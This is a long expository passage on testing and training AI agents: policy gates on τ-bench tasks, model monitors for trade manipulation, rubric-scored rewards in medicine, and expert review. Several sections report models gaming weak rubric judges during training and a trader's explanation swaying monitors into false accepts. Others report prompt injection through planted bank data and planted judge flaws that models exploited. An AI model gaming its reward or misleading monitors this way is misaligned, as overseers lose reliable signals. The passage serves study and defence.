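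Some rules that look sound refuse legitimate work. To find them, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. Any firm with past records can run this test before it turns on a gate.

With the final rules in place, the share of database changes that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline figure depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy's customer confirmation requirement. Under a looser reading, the agent without a gate violated policy in 36.8% of changes. The gated agent made far fewer changes (116 instead of 353) but completed more tasks, so it hadn't simply become inactive.

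### Checking the final state of the database

The airline and the retailer come from the τ-bench family of benchmarks, which test whether an agent reaches the right result under a written company policy. In the original, *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools that read and change a database. The designers wrote each task so that the policy allows only one outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks what the agent told the customer.

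Many of the airline's tools carry out actions that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks in a later version, τ²-bench, left the database wrong without any error message. Their four gates raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the gates, which read the actual booking, and in at most one of 16 without them. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never finished. The gates helped little on tasks for the retailer, whose tools already reject many forbidden actions.

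A single success rate hides how consistent an agent is. The family's measure of repeated success, pass^k, is the chance that an agent completes a task in all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeded in $c$ out of $n$ trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For an agent that succeeded four times out of five, pass^3 is $4/10$, or 40%. Reddy and colleagues measured these rates for GPT-4o-mini:

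| Attempts that must all succeed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

The gates helped most with consistency, more than tripling the share of tasks that the agent completed five times out of five. Stronger models also score lower when every attempt must succeed. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 79% of retail tasks on average but only 58% in all four attempts.

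Current scores vary widely by industry. The top scores are 99.1% on telecom support (Artificial Analysis, *τ²-Bench Telecom*) and 80.0% on airline tasks as of 20 November 2026 (OpenRouter, *τ²-Bench*). Banking is much harder, with a top score of 51.3% by Qwen3.8 Max (Artificial Analysis, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*) and Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. That top score is about double the 25% that *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives for earlier frontier models.

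The banking agent has to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), in which AI models build the agents, counts 2,969 separate facts in the banking material and only 85 in the airline's. Agents built by one of those models passed an average of 5.9% of banking tasks and 55.9% of airline tasks. An agent's score on airline bookings is therefore likely to be a poor guide to its performance in banking.

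The answer keys have faults too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answers or contradictory policies. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set.

A correct database also doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge full conversations from three models on τ-bench. It found violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes, such as stating a nonexistent policy or claiming an action the agent never took. After the researchers disqualified those successes, pass^4 was between 2% and 24%. These figures are rough because they rely on a model judge, which was also one of the three models tested. But a bank customer who is misinformed about the rules may have grounds for complaint even if every database entry is right.

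### Violations spread over several actions

Some violations are visible only across several actions. In wash trading, for example, a trader buys and sells the same shares to create a false impression of activity, and each order can be acceptable by itself. A gate can check for such a pattern if its state includes past actions, as with the same-day resale rule, but someone has to define the pattern in advance.

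Firms therefore also monitor records after the fact. ReguBench, the companion benchmark to ReguSim, tests how well models detect whether a marked trade is one of five kinds of market manipulation, given up to four trades on either side. Its 900 trades are synthetic. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged trades that were manipulative with the share of manipulative trades that the model flagged.

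| Monitor | Account names reveal roles | Neutral account names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| Hand-written rules | | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | | 89.2% |

The models had partly relied on the names, which real manipulators would not supply. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did much better using the same visible trades. But it had been trained on 900 labeled examples from the same generator, while the models had been given none, and real manipulation is less regular than the generated examples. Still, a firm with labeled past cases should try a simple classifier before it pays for a model to read every trade.

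Luo and colleagues also tested whether a trader's explanation affects a monitor. They took 256 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's orders, half of which the gate had refused, and asked four models whether the gate should accept each one. All four had the rules and the state of the account. The table gives the share of refused orders that each monitor wrongly accepted:

| What the monitor received | Claude Fable | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
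|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, rules and state | 6.2% | 11.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| Also the trader's explanation | 14.8% | 14.8% | 17.6% | 18.3% |
| Also an instruction to check each limit | 1.6% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| The explanation and the gate's verdict | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 14.2% |

The explanation raised Claude Fable's false accepts from 8 to 19 of 128, even though the instructions said not to treat it as authoritative. Telling the model to compare the order with each limit reduced false accepts to 2, and the model never rejected a valid order. For the other three models, neither change had a clear effect.

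Every false accept involved an order that exceeded the account's cash, holdings or borrowing limit. No monitor accepted an order that broke the price band or the resale rule. A program can check all of these limits, so a firm should have the gate check them and keep model monitors for patterns that can't be expressed as rules. The monitor should also reach a first verdict before it sees the agent's explanation.

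### Permitted but harmful actions

A gate enforces the policy as written, so it allows any harm that the policy permits. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on a simulated bank account with malicious instructions hidden in the data that the agent reads. The policy lets the agent pay only people named by the user or found in the account's history. Without a gate, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. With the gate, no payment reached the attacker's account in 288 attempts, but in 8 of them the user still lost money because the agent made an unrequested payment to someone the user had paid before.

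The rule also blocked a legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in that bill. Loosening the rule would let the bill through, but it would also help an attacker who can plant a fake one. The firm could ask a person to approve payments to new recipients, and also payments to known recipients when the amount matches no invoice, but each addition would create more work for staff.

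A gate also can't respond to an action the agent never proposes, such as a disclosure it fails to send. Catching that omission requires a separate check that starts from the deadline. A prescription renewal can satisfy every rule on dose, timing and quantity even though the patient should have stopped taking the drug. Recognizing that requires a person or a model to judge the case as a whole.

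## Rubrics scored by a model

A pharmacist who reviews a prescription renewal weighs many factors, and a validator can check only some of them. A clinic can use a rubric for the rest. A model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the marks.

### From criteria to a reward

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The reward for an answer is

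$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Training on a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is ordinary RLVR.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such rubrics to train a small model on about 20,000 medical questions. A larger model wrote a separate rubric for each question, with a reference answer as its guide. One question concerns a man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to an invented answer that recommends all 780 units at once:

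| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met |
| Interprets the blood result | 0.3 | Met |
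| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met |

The answer scores $2.0/5.3\approx0.38$ for a dose that could harm the patient. A correct answer would score higher, so training would still favor it, but the formula gives credit for good arithmetic even when the advice is bad.

### What rubrics added in medicine

Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from:

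| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first and last rows, and turning it into a rubric added the other 4.2. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer was barely better than a plain comparison with a reference answer, so the expert knowledge seems to matter more than the checklist format.

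In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than adding up separate marks.

### Where experts come in

Writing a rubric for every question would take a great deal of experts' time. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, instead write one rubric for a whole task. The researchers work at the investment company Vanguard, and their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query. The method has five steps:

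1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2, depending on whether the documents found answer the question, and explain each grade.
2. The researchers turn the explanations into four criteria: keeping the meaning (weight 0.35), keeping names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 2. A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 earns $0.35+0.125+0.125+0.15=0.75$.
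4. Before training, the researchers check that the rubric ranks rewrites as the experts did, using grades they held back.
5. The training reward is a weighted average of the rubric score and an automatic score for whether the search found the answer.

At five minutes per example, the experts' part takes about one working day, while DeepSeek's training run would have needed centuries of reviewing.

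The agent's searches found an answer in the top three passages for 74.0% of questions. That is six points more than after training on a pass/fail reward (68.0%), but only two points more than when searching with the user's original question (71.9%). Training on the automatic score alone also gave 71.9%, so the experts' criteria helped a little.

The rubric added few useful training examples. With the pass/fail reward, GRPO had differing scores to learn from in only 6.5% of groups. The automatic score raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%. The rubric mainly helped the reward favor better rewrites. Two judges that took no part in training and did not see the rubric rated the resulting answers slightly higher. However, the questions came from a general-knowledge dataset, so the study tests the procedure but not its value in finance.

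### When the judge gives credit too easily

A model trained on a rubric can improve its score by doing better work or by finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these by training the same small model under a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied reference verdicts but took no part in training. The table compares the judges' verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority:

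| Judge | Field | Agreed | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the false accept rate, which is a share of only the criteria that an answer failed to meet. For all three judges, most errors were false accepts.

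The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the strong judge did, and about as well as experts match each other. The weak judge did somewhat worse.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how many of the model's new gains were false:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous measurement, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed within 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The true rates are probably higher, because a gain counted as genuine if even one panel member approved it. In medicine, models two and four times as large showed a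 similar rise under the weak judge.

Training with the weak judge produced false gains and eventually hurt the medical model's performance on HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the strong judge, the score rose until about step 350 and then held.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The examples here are invented:

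| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to stop the drug and call the clinic | Says only to call the clinic |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys | Recommends a lower dose without a reason |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Warns against taking ibuprofen with the drug | Says some drugs interact |

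The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria before training should prevent some errors of the first type with any judge.

### Which errors do most harm in training

A judge's error rate poorly predicts how much its errors will harm training. Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies of faulty checks and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers can stop or reverse learning if the model can learn to produce them. In one study, researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of math questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, a check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When such a trigger worked only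 half the time, the model did not exploit it.

False accepts also seem to do more harm than false rejects when models can't exploit either. In one coding experiment, random errors cut the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong answers to 0.3, compared with 0.75 for the renewal validator. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejects, and 14.6 when most were false accepts. The gap between 16.0 and 14.6 is small next to the "python" result, so a firm should worry most about whether a model can produce a false accept on demand.

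Model judges are especially prone to accepting bad answers. On one math test, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Researchers have also gotten judges to approve an answer consisting only of a colon. In one training run that used a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

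Testing a judge before training can't rule this out, because the model's answers change as it learns. A firm should repeat the test on the model's latest answers, along with empty and meaningless ones. It is unclear how far these findings apply to agents, because most of the studies concern math, 44 of the 46 that trained a model used the Qwen family, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks on agents' actions.

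### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare answers from the original medical model with answers from the version trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

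The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7. It lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria that rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points to safety criteria such as advising the user to see a doctor, which a model can satisfy by adding a standard disclaimer to every answer.

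The comparison without a rubric was also biased, because its instructions told the panel to score conciseness and relevance and to mark down long answers with several errors, all of which count against the trained model. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to these instructions. But no clinicians compared the answers, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Advice that pays for a missed emergency

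Adding up the marks can also rank a worse answer above a better one, even if every mark is right. Suppose a rubric for a patient with chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call emergency services and 3 points for each of ten pieces of advice. An answer that omits the call but gives all the advice scores $30/40=0.75$. An answer that includes the call and six pieces of advice scores $28/40=0.70$. Training would favor the first answer, and a gate with a pass mark of 0.72 would accept only that one.

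*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench. After training, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on coverage, which uses each case's own long list of criteria. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on appropriateness, which uses a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

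The trained model wrote four times as much as before. One answer didn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in. The model replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers detected the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A firm can run the same inexpensive test on its own rubric.

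Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and credits a group only if everything in it holds. If $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

In the chest-pain example, one group could contain the call and two related pieces of advice (16 points), and two other groups could contain four pieces each (12 points per group). The result depends on which six pieces the second answer includes:

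| Scoring | No call, all ten pieces | Call and six pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Three groups, with the six pieces completing two of them | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Three groups, with two of the six pieces in each | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One group for everything | 0 | 0 |

Grouping puts the answers in the right order in the second row but not in the third, because the groups' scores are still added together. Using one large group avoids this, but it often gives every answer the same score, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. If the call is indispensable, a simpler fix is to make the whole score depend on it, which gives scores of 0 and 0.70.

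Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the score. Suppose the model recommends the call in 10% of its answers. Under the plain sum, one more piece of advice adds $3/40=0.075$. Under grouping, if that piece is the last one missing from the first group, it adds an average of $0.1\times16/40=0.04$, because it counts only when the call is there too. Recommending the call when the rest of the group is complete adds $16/40=0.40$, up from 0.25 under the plain sum.

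In the study, changing how the marks were combined helped, but not enough:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Whole rubric, one score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. ProRubric, which also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a "failure clause", recovered 10.8. The clause voids the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Giving a single score for the whole rubric, without grouping, did just as well, which is consistent with what Gunjal and colleagues found.

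Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criterion scores. Both explanations are probably right, since changing how the scores were combined left more than 60% of the loss. The criteria also mattered more in science, where grouping the existing criteria without changing them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

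ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group of criteria, which makes each group a compound criterion, the kind that judges most often credit wrongly. A firm could instead have the judge mark each criterion separately and combine the marks with a program.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. A model trained to imitate example answers scored 66.3, with coverage similar to ProRubric's, but lost 5.7 points on a medical exam. A judge model produced the appropriateness scores, so clinicians might rank the methods differently. Still, a firm with good example answers should try imitation before it trains on a rubric.

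### Slowing the decline, or stopping in time

Several remedies change the training rather than the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. It scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

Researchers trained models on scores from GPT-4o-mini and tracked quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout (randomly omitting criteria during training), the weaker judge's score for the largest medical model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. Omitting about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Omitting 60% made the medical result slightly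 worse than no dropout. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, if each has a 50% chance of omission, both disappear only 25% of the time. Omitting near-duplicates together improved the results further.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the average late in training was 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 without, but the model without dropout had peaked at 67.5. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more than dropout did, but the peak is hard to recognize because the training judge's score keeps rising after it.

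Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this in the model's own probabilities. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then compute how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), the gap is

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, rubric})\big]$$

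The gap is usually negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to do without the rubric what it would do with the rubric in view. The gap tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them in all four runs. It needs no outside judge, but it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end of the run, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

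Another option is to have an agent audit the training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. The model began to exploit them in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It found a weakness sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The auditing agent compared early answers with late ones, using only the questions, answers, scores and rubrics. It detected all six cases and dated their start more accurately than general coding agents did. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three cases each. The comparison covers only runs in which the model exploited a weakness, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

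These remedies act during or after training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and a firm could combine the two approaches.

### Validators for facts, a judge for the rest

The most direct way to limit a judge's errors is to give it less to decide. The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2026), from Baidu's cloud business, describes a financial model trained this way. When the model comments on a company's financial report, a program extracts the figures from the commentary and compares them with figures taken from the report beforehand. The program also checks formatting. A judge scores whether the report supports the commentary's claims, whether the structure fits, and whether the style is professional.

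The report does not measure what this combination adds. Its largest gain, from 62.2 to 82.6 on a test of financial reasoning, came from two earlier stages of training. Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence, as their agent improved by two points when they added a judge's rubric score to an automatic one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, cites work in which combining automatic rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. The loan covenant results also support using programs where they apply, since solver tests kept improving the formulas after a judge's verdicts had stopped helping.

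If a program's fact check only adds points to a total score, good style can make up for a wrong profit figure in a commentary. A firm can prevent that by giving no reward when a required fact is wrong. If that condition is too strict, most answers early in training would score zero, so training might have to start with partial credit. A check on finished work doesn't need partial credit and can require every checkable fact to be right before a judge reads the rest.

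## Expert review and real-world outcomes as feedback

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts. Expert review can also be the feedback signal itself, as when a pharmacist decides whether a prescription renewal was correct. But experts disagree with each other, and seeing an agent's answer first can influence their judgment. Real-world outcomes avoid both problems but have others.

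### How often experts agree

For HealthBench, physicians marked whether chatbots' answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

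Agreement of 77.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time. A judge that marked every criterion as met, without reading anything, would agree with a physician almost as often as a second physician does. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If every case had two graders, chance agreement would be $0.77^2+0.23^2\approx0.646$, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.775-0.646}{1-0.646}\approx0.36$$

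Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of criteria marked as met. Here chance agreement is 0.354, which gives an AC1 of about 0.65 for the same verdicts. Kappa and AC1 can differ even more when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged whether comments by human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. If a firm reports only one of these figures, its reviewers can look almost unanimous or barely better than chance, depending on which one it reports.

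HealthBench uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that marks everything as met would score only about 0.44. On a sample of 3,000 examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against each other. MedHELM, another medical benchmark, had a similar result with a different measure. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports reliability scores of 0.47 between clinicians and a panel of models, and 0.43 between clinicians.

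### Why disagreement limits what a score can show

These results don't show that the models judge better than physicians. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that each physician errs independently with probability $e$. Two physicians disagree when exactly one of them errs:

$$2e(1-e)=0.225,\quad\text{so}\quad e\approx0.13$$

A flawless judge would then agree with a single physician only 87% of the time. A judge that agreed 95% of the time would have to reproduce some of the physician's errors. In reality, physicians also share some mistakes, so their error rate could be higher than their disagreement suggests. And some cases may have no single right answer.

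High agreement with human reviewers can also hide a model judge's most important errors, which are the failures it passes. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces and used a model to judge whether they met each requirement. Human reviewers who didn't see its verdicts agreed with the judge 92.9% of the time, but the judge had passed 29.5% of the cases that a reviewer marked as failed.

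Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A clinic may therefore gain more from giving its reviewers complete files than from replacing the strictest or most lenient ones. Still, missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

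### Second readers and adjudication

A second reader reveals disagreements, and a third person can settle them, which is called adjudication. With the error rate of 13% from above, two independent reviewers would both be wrong on 1.7% of cases and would disagree on 22.5%. If a third reviewer with the same error rate settled the disagreements, the share of wrong final verdicts would be

$$0.017+0.225\times0.13\approx4.6\%$$

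This cuts the errors by almost two-thirds, but it takes more than twice as many reviews. The adjudicator never sees cases where both reviewers made the same mistake. If the reviewers disagreed because the file was incomplete, the adjudicator has to guess too.

Barres and colleagues measured how such procedures change the result. Two reviewers first checked the judge's verdicts blind, meaning without seeing them. They then saw the verdicts and could change their answers, and finally they discussed their disagreements:

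| Stage | Reviewers agreed with each other | Both overruled the judge | Judge was right, where reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 90.4% | 20 verdicts | 97.6% |
| After seeing the judge's verdicts | 94.0% | 6 verdicts | 99.3% |
| After discussion | 98.7% | 20 verdicts | 97.8% |

Measuring the judge only at the second stage would have put its error rate at 0.7% instead of 2.4%. Part of that drop may be legitimate, because the judge quotes evidence that a reviewer could have overlooked. But after discussion the reviewers again overruled 20 verdicts, not necessarily the same ones, which suggests some reviewers had deferred to the judge too easily.

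### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

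Physicians given correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases it concerned, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Physicians chose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, part of the difference comes from correct advice helping the first group. Measuring the harm from the errors alone would have required a group that received no advice.

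Studies that record an expert's opinion before showing the machine's can directly measure how often seeing the machine's opinion leads the expert into error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumor cells, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. The change corrected an error 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments).

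The rate at which experts adopt wrong AI answers can be much lower when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists were misled in 10% of those.

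Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a colored rating for each case, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The warnings would probably help less with errors that all the models share.

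### Why an approval is weaker evidence than an independent decision

An approval counts as evidence only to the extent that the reviewer would have rejected a wrong answer. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 prescription renewals and gets 100 wrong. In this invented example, one pharmacist decides each case independently, and another sees the agent's decision and approves or rejects it:

| | Independent decision matches the agent's | Pharmacist approves the agent's decision |
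|---|---|---|
| 900 right renewals | 810 | 882 |
| 100 wrong renewals | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 820 | 922 |
| Share of these that were wrong | 1.2% | 4.3% |

An approved renewal is more than three times as likely to be wrong as a matched one, even though the approval rate (92.2%) is higher than the match rate (82.0%). Training on approvals would make this worse, because the agent could get more of them by becoming more persuasive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked agents' work missed small but important errors. A redesigned display of the agent's steps made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

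AI can still help reviewers in some cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether lawsuits met the requirements for a judgment against a defendant who had not responded. An AI assistant improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%. A clinic can use this kind of help for everyday decisions and still have pharmacists decide a random share of cases before they see the agent's answer. It can also plant known errors, as the trials did, to measure how many its reviewers catch, as long as it stops those errors before they reach a patient.

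### Problems with outcomes

A loan default, a tax audit or an adverse drug reaction can expose an error that every reviewer missed, but such outcomes usually arrive late. A borrower may default three years after the agent approved the loan, when the firm has already replaced the agent.

They can also be rare, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. If an agent succeeds in one of every 50 attempts, 72% of groups of sixteen contain no success. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which trains agents to run simulated businesses, describes this problem with small groups.

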